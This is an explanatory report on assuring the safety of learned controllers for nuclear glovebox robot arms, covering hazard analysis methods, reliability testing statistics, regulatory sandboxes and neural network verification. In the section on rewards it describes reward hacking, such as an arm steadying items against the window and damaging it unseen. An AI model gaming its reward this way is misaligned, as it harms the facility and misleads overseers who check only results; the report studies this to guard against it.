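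The team then used a method called SHARD to study the learning software itself. They used the results to specify the safety requirements for the learned component, according to the University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025). SHARD adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) that chemical engineers use on pipework. HAZOP analysts follow each pipe through the design and apply guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to the flow. SHARD analysts follow the flow of information and consider whether a message could be missing, unexpected, early, late or wrong, and whether a wrong value would be obvious or subtle. For example, if the cameras report an item's position late, the arm reaches for where the item used to be. A simple range check would catch a position outside the glovebox, but probably not one that is a centimetre out.

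Neither method requires understanding how the network works internally, so both work on a learned controller much as they do on ordinary software. Analysts can use them to work out what a wrong command would do, but not which camera images will produce one or how often that will happen.

Imrie and Stefanakos summarise the top-level safety requirements that the team derived from the two analyses. The arm must classify objects correctly, put them in the right place, handle them safely and complete its tasks reliably. It must also preserve the integrity of the glovebox and the arrangement of its contents.

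The team set strict requirements by assuming that nobody would correct the arm's mistakes by hand, that no sensor outside the system would help, and that the autonomous system would be solely responsible for safety. A real facility could be less strict, for instance by using a separate instrument to catch wrongly sorted items. But the team also assumed that someone had already disentangled the objects, which makes the problem easier. If two cables are knotted together, lifting one drags the other across the box. A dutyholder that adopted York's requirements would have to decide who does the disentangling and analyse the hazards of that job too, including the risk of a puncture if a person does it using the gloves.

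### SACE, for the whole robot

York's researchers have also published SACE, a general eight-stage method for autonomous systems. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe it as an addition to a conventional safety process, which they assume the organisation already has. The safety case is meant to support two main claims: that the system is safe within a defined operating context, and that it stays safe if it leaves that context.

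| Stage | What the engineers do | Example for the glovebox arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the system may decide, where it works and what situations it will meet | It may sort items up to 5 kg but not cut them |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Find the decisions that could cause harm, and the conditions in which they would | It carries a long rod towards a window it cannot see |
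| 3. Safe operating concept | State how the system must behave to avoid those scenarios | It keeps everything it holds clear of the windows |
| 4. Safety requirements | Turn that behaviour into requirements for subsystems | The cameras measure the rod's length to a set accuracy |
| 5. Design | Justify the design against the requirements | Two camera angles cover the whole workspace |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for dangerous failures within the design | A camera freezes and keeps sending its last image |
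| 7. Operation outside the context | Make sure the system recognises the boundary and has a safe response | It puts down an item that is too heavy |
| 8. Verification | Gather evidence that the system meets its requirements | Trials, simulation and analysis |

In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) began using SACE to build a safety case for a hypothetical system in which AI is added to RAICo's existing nuclear glovebox with two robot arms. They had finished the first two stages and started the third, and estimated that the whole project was about 40% complete.

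The second stage shows what SACE adds to ordinary failure analysis. For each decision the robot has to make, the analysts list its options and compare the real situation with the one its software registers. Suppose the arm has to decide whether its path is clear. It stops whenever the software registers an obstacle, and if the path is actually clear, the unnecessary stop is merely inconvenient. The danger arises when the path is blocked but the software registers it as clear. This can happen without any component breaking, so an analysis that considers only broken components could miss it.

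In one scenario described by Mulvana and colleagues, an arm carrying an object keeps moving although its own mounting frame is in the way, which could damage the frame and breach the containment. They derived the requirement that a travelling arm "shall maintain safe separation" from the frame. In another scenario, the arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached and spreads contamination. The corresponding requirement is for the arm to have the correct tool attached whenever it grasps something.

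The analysis generated so many outcomes that the team had to rank them by severity to find the ones that could harm people. The team also limited the study to four activities: travelling to a destination, grasping, classifying objects and preparing to cut a sample. Passing items out of the box autonomously was a known hazard, but the team left it for later because it did not think current technology could do it. The team estimated that a first safety case of this kind roughly doubles the time an organisation spends on safety assurance.

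SACE gave the team no way to confirm that they had considered every relevant environmental condition, so they relied on peer review. This would worry a dutyholder more than the cost. Reviewers do find omissions, but they tend to have the same background as the analysts and may overlook the same things. The July 2026 revision of SACE mainly changed the verification stage.

Mulvana and colleagues also conclude that engineers cannot apply SACE once they have chosen the hardware, because the results are supposed to shape the design. Yet they say that very few autonomous systems in the nuclear industry would be designed from scratch, and theirs was not. The owner of a sixty-year-old glovebox can still do the analysis, but some of the best remedies, such as moving a frame or thickening a window, may be impractical, so the software requirements must cover whatever the hardware cannot fix.

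### AMLAS, for the learned component

SACE stops at the requirements for subsystems. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS, York's six-stage companion method for components that use machine learning. AMLAS is designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Reinforcement learning has no such labels, so York had to adapt the method, and the result is called AMLAS-RL (Imrie and colleagues).

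| Stage | Supervised learning | Change for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Define the component's role and the safety requirements it has to meet | None |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into properties that engineers can measure on a model | Judge sequences of actions, because single actions are hard to call safe or unsafe |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data sets | Write plans for training, internal testing and independent verification |
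| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | Record the reward function and the reasons for it |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model independently on new data | Add scenarios that could expose unsafe ways of earning reward |
| 6. Deployment | Check the component inside the complete system | Log the sequence of events that led to each error |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the second stage with a self-driving car that must detect stop signs. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per thousand miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then use the number of signs on the road, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to work out what the detector has to achieve. It must find a stop sign in 95% of frames once the car is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and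 place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Paterson and colleagues then replace all three requirements with one that machine-learning engineers can test directly, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This standard score combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors. The detector must reach it in rain, fog and glare, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. They recognise that developers must show that meeting the score satisfies the three original requirements. This is hard to do because two detectors can get the same score with different mixtures of errors, and a missed stop sign is not equivalent to a false alarm.

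The same reasoning applies to the glovebox. If the arm makes 40,000 carrying movements a year and the dutyholder can accept one hard knock on a window in ten years, the arm may knock a window hard in no more than one movement in 400,000. Stage 2 produces that figure, and someone then has to find evidence that the arm meets it.

AMLAS-RL changes stage 3 the most. A reinforcement learner generates its own experience, usually in a simulator, so there is no fixed data set to inspect. The plans must therefore specify how training will cover the range of situations the robot will meet. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while building the controller.

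Imrie and colleagues tried their method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The vehicle must succeed in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. It appeared to meet all three requirements in 500 random trials. The verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of the three requirements. The random trials had included too few starts near the obstacle to reveal this.

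Even the random trials are weaker evidence than Imrie and colleagues take them to be. The requirement limits the time in unsafe zones, but the test result is an average over all missions, about 16 steps. If half the missions spent 2 steps there and half spent 30, the average would be 16, but half the missions would break the limit. An average does not measure long exposure on a single mission, which the hazard analysis had identified as the danger.

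The nuclear industry has little experience yet of applying any of this to learned control. Both applications in ONR's latest sandbox used supervised learning to interpret images, and ONR reports only limited use of AI in safety-related functions at nuclear installations.

### Putting numbers on "do not damage the containment"

The engineer still has to make "safe separation" measurable for the sorting arm by setting limits on position, speed and force. The figures here are illustrative.

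Let d be the shortest distance from the window to any part of the arm, the gripper or the item it is holding. The item has to count, since a 30-centimetre rod extends the arm by 30 centimetres. If the arm is moving towards the window at speed v, it travels a distance v × t before the brakes respond, where t is the reaction time, and then another v²/2a while slowing down at a rate a. Adding an allowance e for error in the predicted position gives the requirement

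v × t + v²/2a + e ≤ d

at every moment. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and an allowance of 5 millimetres, an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second needs 46 millimetres of clearance. At 50 millimetres per second it needs about 11. A tester can check this rule against recorded movements, and a mathematician can try to prove that the controller obeys it. It mentions neither neural networks nor waste.

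The force limit covers contact that happens anyway. Engineers can test a sample window, find the load that cracks it and set the arm's maximum force well below that. A limit of 50 newtons lets the arm hold up an item of about 5 kilograms. Pressing a flat square centimetre of metal against the window with that force produces a pressure of 0.5 megapascals. The same force through a sharp tip with an area of 0.1 square millimetres produces 500 megapascals, so a limit that protects a window may not protect a glove from puncture.

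For gloves, the engineer has to limit the arm's position instead, forbidding it to enter the space around them. But gloves move, and nuclear gloveboxes usually run slightly below room pressure so that any leak flows inwards, which tends to draw the gloves into the box. Unless someone ties the gloves back or covers them, the forbidden space must include everywhere a glove could hang, which may be much of the workspace.

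### Why "handle the object safely" is harder

York's requirement to handle objects safely doesn't reduce to numbers in the same way. The safe grip force alone depends on the item. A two-finger gripper holds an item by friction, so each finger must press with a force of at least mg/2μ to stop it slipping, where mg is the item's weight and μ is the coefficient of friction. The force must also be too low to crush the item.

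A half-kilogram can with a friction coefficient of 0.3 needs about 8 newtons from each finger. If oil lowers the coefficient to 0.1, each finger must apply about 25 newtons. If corrosion has also weakened the can so that it collapses at 20 newtons, no grip force is safe, and the arm should scoop the can up or leave it alone. However, nobody knows the friction or the crushing strength of an item that has just fallen out of an old canister.

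Grip force is only a small part of safe handling. The arm should keep an open bottle upright, avoid lifting a bag by a torn corner and put a brittle item down gently. An experienced operator does these things without a list, and no list could cover every such case.

Engineers can still extract parts of the requirement, such as the rule about attaching the correct tool and possibly a maximum drop height. For the rest, they can set a success rate for named types of item. Adelard recommends this form of requirement for AI components, with a stated range of inputs and an acceptable level of performance that may differ between kinds of error. An AI component will get some inputs wrong, so it cannot meet a requirement to be right every time. A success rate is measurable, but it allows some bad handling, and the dutyholder has to show that the box and its contents can tolerate it.

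### If engineers could specify the right action, would they need learning?

Adelard concludes more generally that tasks that need learning tend to lack a complete specification, and without one nobody can list every way the component might fail. Conventional software assurance assumes a complete specification that gives the right behaviour for every input. Adelard argues that if engineers had a deterministic way to identify that behaviour for a given task, they could probably program it without AI.

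Experience with the RAICo glovebox gives the argument some support. Mulvana and colleagues found that in a significant number of cases, where the right action was easy to state, they could easily replace an autonomous decision with a predefined automatic behaviour.

The argument is weaker where checking an answer is easier than finding one. A short program can check whether a proposed path keeps the arm 20 millimetres from every wall, but finding a quick path through a cluttered box is much harder. Adelard suggests elsewhere in the same report that conventional software could sometimes check an AI's output before anyone uses it. Engineers also sometimes have a planner that gives good answers too slowly for a moving robot, and they train a network to imitate it. They then have a specification but still want the network for its speed.

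More importantly for a safety case, the dutyholder can specify what the arm must never do without fully describing good sorting. The arm must not hit a window, enter the space around the gloves, exceed a force limit or move while someone's hands are in the box. This list is short, and most of it concerns geometry and forces, whatever the waste is.

Taylor and Benjumea, in *Nuclear Inspection Case Study*, take this approach with a small wheeled robot that photographs a room containing radioactive material. They expect to have no complete map of the room beforehand, so they cannot specify the robot's route. They can still specify safety properties, which a separate rule-based function enforces by bringing the robot to a safe state when it is about to violate one.

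A list of forbidden states is not enough on its own, because an arm that never moves obeys every item on it. The dutyholder also needs some requirement for useful work. The list can only be as complete as the hazard analysis behind it, and some entries are hard to check. For example, checking "do not bring a sharp object near a glove" depends on recognising that an object is sharp, which may need another neural network. A rule that keeps every object away from the gloves avoids the need to identify sharp objects, but it reduces the working space.

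### Rewards that miss the requirement

Reinforcement learning adds another translation, from the requirements into a numerical reward, and the controller learns only from the reward. Adelard stresses that developers have to justify that the reward represents the requirements, so that meeting all of them earns the highest reward. It must also be impossible for a controller to earn the highest reward without meeting every requirement.

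A simple reward easily breaks that rule, because it penalizes a violation without forbidding it. Suppose the arm gains 1 point for each item it sorts and loses 10 for touching a window. A hasty controller that sorts 30 more items in a shift than a careful one, but hits the window twice, finishes 10 points ahead. Developers can raise the penalty, or they can keep penalties separate from the reward and train the controller to hold them below a threshold. In the usual form of the second method, which Imrie and colleagues describe, the threshold applies to the expected penalty, so it limits only an average.

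Simple mistakes are another danger. In the formulas that Imrie and colleagues print for their vehicle, a collision has a cost of minus 10 and the reward subtracts the cost, so a collision would increase the reward by 10. Their formal property for reaching the goal has a similar error. It uses the code number for a collision, so read literally it requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The vehicle hit the obstacle in fewer than 8% of trials, so these errors are almost certainly in the write-up and not in the software. Since they appeared even in a paper about careful assurance, a dutyholder should have someone independent check this step.

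Even when the reward formula is correct, a controller may find an unintended way to score well, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse. It arrives on time and hits nothing, but this could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. In a glovebox, an arm might learn to steady slippery items by pressing them against the window. If the reward penalised only contact between the arm itself and the window, this would incur no penalty. Every item would still reach the right container, so a supervisor who checked only the containers would not notice that the window was gradually being scratched.

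Adelard also warns that correct behaviour can look like a failure. An arm that moves away from an item may be malfunctioning or may be approaching it from a better angle, and an operator who can't tell which may stop it unnecessarily. The wall-pressing arm needs a requirement that covers its movement as well as the result, such as a limit on contact between the wall and anything the arm holds, but analysts have to anticipate the problem before they can write one. Adelard proposes a catalogue of typical AI failures, with guidewords to prompt analysts as "more" and "less" do in a HAZOP, but in March 2026 it still listed this as a subject for research.

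## How far testing can support a reliability claim

The most direct way to find out how often the sorting arm fails is to run it many times and count the failures. Nuclear engineers already do this with conventional software. EDF Energy (2012), for example, included statistical testing in a reactor safety report's justification of software-based systems. Testers give the software realistic inputs and record whether it succeeds, without needing to know how it works inside. This black-box approach suits a neural network, which nobody can check by reading it, but it requires many tests.

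### Counting failure-free tests

Let p be the probability that the arm fails on any one test, for instance by hitting the window while it carries an item. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of passes is unlikely, so testers who see one can rule out large values of p. By convention, they often rule out every value that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most p, they need enough passes to satisfy

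(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, the number of tests is about 3/p.

| Claimed limit on p | Failure-free tests needed | Time at ten minutes each, without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 1.5 hours |
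| 0.01 | 299 | 2 days |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | 21 days |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | 208 days |

The top row roughly matches ONR's limit on software claims made without special justification, and the bottom row roughly matches its limit with full justification. ONR would want more than a test record in either case. The illustrative requirement of one hard knock in 400,000 movements is stricter than both. Supporting it by testing would take about 1.2 million movements without a hard knock, or 30 years for an arm that makes 40,000 movements a year.

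Testers can finish sooner by running several identical arms at once. They can also run the tests in a simulator, if they can show that it is accurate enough. They may allow one failure if they decide on that rule beforehand, but this raises the number of tests needed from about 3/p to about 4.7/p.

### What the count assumes

The formula assumes that testers draw the trials from real use. Suppose that long rods make up 1% of the items, and that the arm hits the window with one rod in 20 but never with anything else. Its overall failure probability is then 0.0005, which is within a claim of 0.001. If the next canister contains only long rods, the failure probability becomes 0.05, a hundred times higher, although the arm has not changed. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2026) objects to assessing self-driving cars with a single unknown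 accident probability per mile. A single figure for the arm has the same weakness, because it is an average over one mixture of items.

The trials also have to be independent. A hundred items from one canister, sorted in one afternoon under the same lights, provide less evidence than a hundred items from a hundred canisters. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives an example in which a growing run of passes eventually lowers the assessor's confidence. A very long run can suggest that the tests are so alike that passing one almost guarantees passing the next, in which case thousands of passes provide little more evidence than one.

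This reversal does not happen if the assessor thinks the software might have no faults at all, because a long run of passes then also makes that more plausible. An assessor might believe this of a short program in a reactor's protection system, but it is much harder to believe of a network that interprets camera images, so the arm's dutyholder would have to vary the test conditions deliberately and record how.

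Testers must also recognise every failure. If the arm scrapes the window too lightly for anyone to notice, the test counts as a pass. An automatic force measurement would catch more of these scrapes than a person watching a screen.

Finally, the formula applies only to a controller that stays unchanged. Reactor engineers normally take a safety system offline after a failure, fix it and start a new sequence of tests. Starting again is even more necessary for a network. A programmer who corrects one rule can sometimes show that the others are unaffected, but retraining the arm to handle rods may alter every weight, and so change how it handles cans that it used to grip well. If the arm passes 2,900 tests, fails the next and is retrained, the earlier passes do not count towards the 3,000 needed for the new controller. The team can reuse the old test items to look for new mistakes, but if it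 trained the network on them, a pass may show only that the network has learned those items.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of reliability when a team can retrain and retest a controller until it passes. A controller with a failure probability just above 0.001 has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests by luck. If a team retrains it 20 times without improving it, and tests each version, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The safety case therefore has to include the results for the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

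### What doubt does to the claim

Suppose the arm passes its 3,000 tests, and the dutyholder is 95% confident that p is at most 0.001. A risk calculation needs the chance that the next movement will fail, allowing for everything the dutyholder is unsure about. This is the expected value of p, an average over its possible values weighted by how likely each one is. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculate how high it could be. Let y be the claimed limit and x the probability that the claim is wrong. If the claim is right, the worst possible value of p is y. If it is wrong, the worst possible value is 1, meaning that the arm always fails. The expected value is therefore at most

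(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

With x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, this comes to about 0.05, or one failure in 20. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt about the claim, so tightening the claim to one in a million at the same 95% confidence would still leave about 0.05.

This is a worst case, and it looks extreme for an arm that has passed 3,000 tests. A statistician who started by treating all values of p as equally likely would put its expected value after those tests at about 1 in 3,000. But that figure depends on the tests being independent, representative and correctly scored. Bloomfield and colleagues let x include the chance that such assumptions are false, in which case the passes may be a poor guide to the real glovebox. They accept that an assessor could assume something milder than certain failure, such as a claim that is wrong by no more than a factor of 100, but they think this would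 be harder to defend.

An expert can also work backwards from a target. To support an expected failure probability of 0.001, the expert could show with 99.91% confidence that the true failure probability, p, is below 0.0001, a limit ten times stricter. By the test formula, that confidence requires about 70,000 failure-free tests, or 16 months at ten minutes each. Even that would not be enough unless the dutyholder was also more than 99.9% sure that the test rig represented the real box, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure.

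Engineers already make rough allowances for doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the computerised protection system at Sizewell B, where doubts about how the software had been developed raised the judged failure probability tenfold. They also asked 12 specialists to judge a safety system from a published case study. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 0.01, yet their expected value was about 0.01. A failure probability cannot fall below zero but can be far higher than expected, so a small chance of a large underestimate raises the average considerably. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore add a companion principle to ALARP, that a dutyholder should be as confident in its claims as is reasonably practicable.

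*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies similar reasoning to systems that have already passed a demanding approval process, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where such a process went badly wrong. The limit on the expected probability of failure becomes (1 − x)y + xq, where y is the claimed probability, x is the assessor's doubt about that claim, and q is a worst-case probability that the assessor can defend even if the claim is false. If an assessor is 99% confident in a failure probability of one in a billion, and sure that the true value is no worse than one in a thousand, the expected value could still be about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claim.

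A fall-back claim can therefore be worth more than a stricter main claim. If the glovebox dutyholder can show that the arm would hit the window in no more than one movement in 100 even if the test results were misleading, the bound drops from about 0.05 to about 0.0015. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) finds that fall-back arguments improve what a dutyholder can claim during early operation, even when they support only modest levels of safety. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) notes that regulators like to see such extra material, although it would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

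Experience in service also reduces the doubt, but how quickly depends on the claim. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor with 80% confidence in a limit of one in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free operations before the bound falls to one in 10,000. The bound for the arm falls faster because its claim is more modest. If the assessor starts with 95% confidence in a limit of 0.001 and no fall-back claim, 20 independent movements in service without a hit would reduce the bound from about 0.05 to about 0.002, because an arm that nearly always failed would have hit something by then. But the arm would have to make those movements in the real box while the bound was still high.

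### The 2023 regulatory sandbox

British regulators have considered whether anyone can put a reliability figure on a learned component in a glovebox. In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency ran the nuclear industry's first regulatory sandbox. Their findings are in *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, named after the government scheme that helped pay for it.

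An expert panel chose two uses of AI: inspecting structures for defects, and controlling a robotic glovebox that processes highly radioactive material. Adelard drafted a mock safety, security and environment case for the participants to criticise. In an initial workshop, regulators, operators and specialists identified the hardest problems in each application, and in later sessions they examined four topics for each. Groups of about 15 people worked best. The findings are expert judgement, because the participants built and tested nothing.

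The group considered two arrangements for the glovebox. In one, a person steered the arms while AI used force feedback to discourage collisions. In the other, the arms worked autonomously under remote human supervision. One of the four topics the group discussed was whether a safety case could include a numerical reliability claim for the AI component itself. The group did not think this was possible at present, and thought that assigning such numbers could "drive the wrong behaviours". It also mentioned earlier unsuccessful attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, the standard grading of how reliable a safety function must be.

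The group expected rigorous testing to be essential, but thought it might not be enough on its own to support a reliability claim. It preferred to judge the whole system by whether its outputs met the requirements. Where a failure of the AI, or an unintended effect of using it, could have significant consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency advise the user to assume that it has happened and set the AI component's failure probability to 1. They intend this as a cautious assumption until there are techniques for assessing the uncertainty.

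This is stricter than the 0.3 that ONR's general guide allows for ordinary software. It amounts to setting x to 1 in the formula that Bloomfield and colleagues use, as if there were no confidence in any claim about the controller. The dutyholder then has to prevent a breach by other means, and the analysis stays valid however badly the network behaves. But a network that has passed 30,000 tests gets no more credit than one that has passed none, so the safety case gives the operator no reason to pay for the better one. The operator might still prefer it for practical reasons, such as fewer stoppages and less wear on the protective equipment.

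The group also concluded that an operator that moves a trained network to a new phase of work should assume the existing training data are inadequate unless it can show otherwise. Lighting, temperature and ageing motors can all change performance, so some tests that a manufacturer would normally run at the factory may have to take place on site. Like Adelard, the group recommended freezing the network. It also thought that industrial robots' service records, which may cover many hours, could support modest reliability claims. Such a record would be good evidence about an arm's motors and brakes, but much weaker evidence about a newly trained network that controls them.

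### The 2026 sandbox

The next sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and reached a more open conclusion, though on easier applications. It brought together more than 20 people from ten organisations to discuss four industry examples (ONR, 2026). All four used supervised learning to interpret images or video, and none controlled a robot's movements.

| Application | What the network does | Performance | What else limits the harm |
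|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection (two examples) | Finds defects in radiographs and decides which need action | Target: detect 90% of actionable defects, at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect and a sample of the rest |
| Radioactive sludge | Watches video of falling sludge to estimate how runny it is | Preliminary target: at least two correct in every set of three drops | Qualified staff decide how full to fill the storage skip |
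| Waste sorting | Picks out specific items by sight | Currently about 80% detection | A gamma detector checks the items it picks out |

These targets are far easier to test than a claim about breaching containment. With p = 0.1, the formula requires detecting only 29 flawed welds in a row, and the target matches the current industry standard. But ONR notes that good manufacturing produces few defects to learn from, so developers may need artificial images or data from other applications. They would then have to show that these resemble real flaws.

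The sorting example is the closest to the glovebox arm, but its 80% figure offers limited reassurance. People currently sort the items by eye with gamma checks and put none in the wrong category. The operator wants to work faster while keeping that record. As ONR describes it, the detector measures the items the network has picked out, so it would catch a false alarm but might never measure an item the network missed.

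ONR found no fundamental reason the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation, but added that each would depend on its detailed design and how much assurance went into it. This does not overturn the 2023 view. A target for how many defects a network should find is a performance requirement, and the rest of the process limits the consequences of a missed defect. In weld inspection, a person can also check the network's answer against the same radiograph. People have much less time to intervene when a robot arm is already moving towards a window.

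According to ONR's summary of its latest research, researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure AI where a failure would have significant consequences. But ONR now sees signs that, in some applications, designing the surrounding system suitably may allow a dutyholder to demonstrate adequate safety.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Many of the tests in an ordinary trial are of easy cases. If rods make up 1% of the items, 3,000 random tests include only about 30 of them, and an arm that hits the window with one rod in 20 has a 22% chance of handling them all without hitting it. A tester who suspects rods can use them in half the tests, and with 1,500 rods the problem is almost certain to appear. The tester can then multiply the failure rate for rods by 0.01, their share of real use, to find how much they add to the overall failure rate. This works only if the tester suspects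 the right items and knows how common they are. It also leaves just 1,500 tests for everything else, which can only support a claim that the failure rate for those items is below about 1 in 500.

In a simulator, engineers can use a search program to find failures. The program varies the items, the lighting and the starting pose, keeps the variations that bring the arm closest to the window, and varies those again. In an hour, it may find a collision that random testing would take months to produce. Developers can study that collision, but the search does not give a failure rate, because it favors difficult cases.

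Other methods estimate rare probabilities by splitting the failure into stages and estimating the probability of each. Suppose the gripper comes within 5 centimetres of the window in 1 simulated movement in 100. Engineers save those moments, restart the simulation from each of them many times with fresh random disturbances, and find that 1 restart in 50 comes within 1 centimetre. When they restart from those closer moments, 1 run in 20 ends in contact. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimated probability of contact of 1 in 100,000, and this takes far fewer runs than simulating full movements until enough collisions occur. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator and its assumed mixture of items. It can also be far too low if the arm sometimes reaches the window in a way that the saved moments rarely include, such as a sudden lunge after a camera error.

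Testers can also introduce faults deliberately, such as freezing a camera image, delaying a message, shifting a joint reading by a few degrees or putting oil on an item, and watch how the arm responds. They can choose faults from the failures found in a SHARD analysis. ONR and the Environment Agency's participants thought it would be hard to train an AI system to recognise a failed camera or light, and recommended conventional protection against such faults. Testers can check whether that protection works by introducing the faults, but they cannot learn from this how often cameras freeze in service or what happens with faults that nobody thought to try.

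None of these tests can simply be added to the 3,000, because the formula applies only to trials that represent real use. They are most useful for finding faults before the count begins, such as the simulated vehicle's trouble when starting near the obstacle, which random trials had missed. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the search may have been poor.

### Combining proof, simulation and physical tests

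*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous environments, recommends using proof, simulation and physical tests together and comparing their results. Simulation can include more detail than the simplified models used in most proofs, and it allows many more runs than a laboratory can carry out on the real robot.

For the glovebox arm, engineers might start by proving that a rule for slowing down near the window always leaves enough clearance, assuming that the gripper holds each item rigidly. They then simulate thousands of movements with realistic friction and find that long rods sometimes tilt in the gripper, so that one end swings towards the window. Next, they measure the tilt in physical trials with real rods. If the end of a rod moves by up to 30 millimetres, they add that to the allowance for position error and redo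 the proof. Even one physical trial can show that an assumption in the proof is wrong, although a few hundred are too few to show that a breach is a one-in-a-million event.

The white paper cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2017), who examined 33 software bugs from one robot's field tests and could reproduce all but one in a simulator that represented the surroundings only crudely. Many bugs evidently do not depend on fine physical detail. But the researchers already knew which bugs to look for, and reproducing a known bug is easier than discovering it. The result also applies less well to a gripper handling rusty metal, where small differences in friction can determine whether the arm drops an item.

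The tools can also fail. A simulator may misrepresent friction, and the system may have too many possible states for a model checker to examine. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* advises developers to consider how each tool could fail and how that would affect the safety argument. It also suggests reserving the strongest methods for the most critical components, so that a team does not have to prove everything about the whole robot.

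In practice, a proof and a test programme share assumptions, so the remaining doubts about them cannot simply be multiplied together. If each had a 5% chance of being misleading, the chance that both misled would be 0.25% only if the two were independent. Both may rely on the same list of hazards, the same estimate of the heaviest item and the same drawing of the glovebox, and one wrong dimension on that drawing could undermine both. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how separate lines of argument combine as subtle and still a matter for research. A dutyholder can reduce the overlap by having different people measure the glovebox and build the two models, but it has no established way to calculate how much doubt remains.

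## What can be proved about a trained neural network

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including those that fall between tests. Engineers search for such proofs with programs called verifiers, which have become far faster since 2017 and can now prove or disprove many properties of small networks in seconds. Verifiers work best when the network's inputs are a few measured quantities, such as distances and speeds. Camera images and physical contact, two of the main reasons for training a controller, are much harder to include in a proof.

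### Stating a property and searching for a violation

To verify a network, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in that region. Suppose the arm's motion controller is a small network that takes in joint angles, speeds and the clearance to the window, and outputs a speed towards the window. The region might be every input with a clearance between 20 and 30 millimetres. The condition might be a commanded speed of at most 100 millimetres per second, for which the earlier stopping rule requires 17.5 millimetres of clearance.

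The verifier then searches the region for an input that breaks the condition. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that input. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the condition holds throughout the region. It may also run out of time without establishing either result.

A tiny network shows where the difficulty comes from. Most verifiers handle networks built from ReLUs, a simple nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input x and the output

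y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. One of the two terms is always zero, so y ranges from 0 to 1. The simplest method for proving that y never exceeds 1.5, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The method therefore cannot prove the limit of 1.5, although the limit is true, because it adds the maxima of two terms that peak at opposite ends of the range of x.

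Splitting the input at zero solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and y lies between 0 and 1. In the other half, the first term is zero and y has the same range. The two halves cover every input, so y never exceeds 1. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 0.9, splitting could not have proved it, and a search would soon have found the violation at x = 1.

### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

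Bound propagation computes limits layer by layer, from the inputs to the output. Modern tools use straight lines as bounds, as well as fixed numbers. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the line joining the function's two end points. In the tiny network, the first term is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting, because the lines preserve the fact that both terms depend on the same input.

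The lines still overestimate. At z = 0, the ReLU outputs 0 but the line gives 0.5. In a network with many layers, these errors build up until the bounds are too loose to prove anything. The verifier then has to split the problem into cases, either by dividing the input region or by treating positive and negative inputs to one ReLU separately. It computes new bounds for each case, discards the cases it can now prove, and splits the rest again. This procedure is called branch and bound. The best tools in both 2025 and 2026 used it, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Those tools run on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once.

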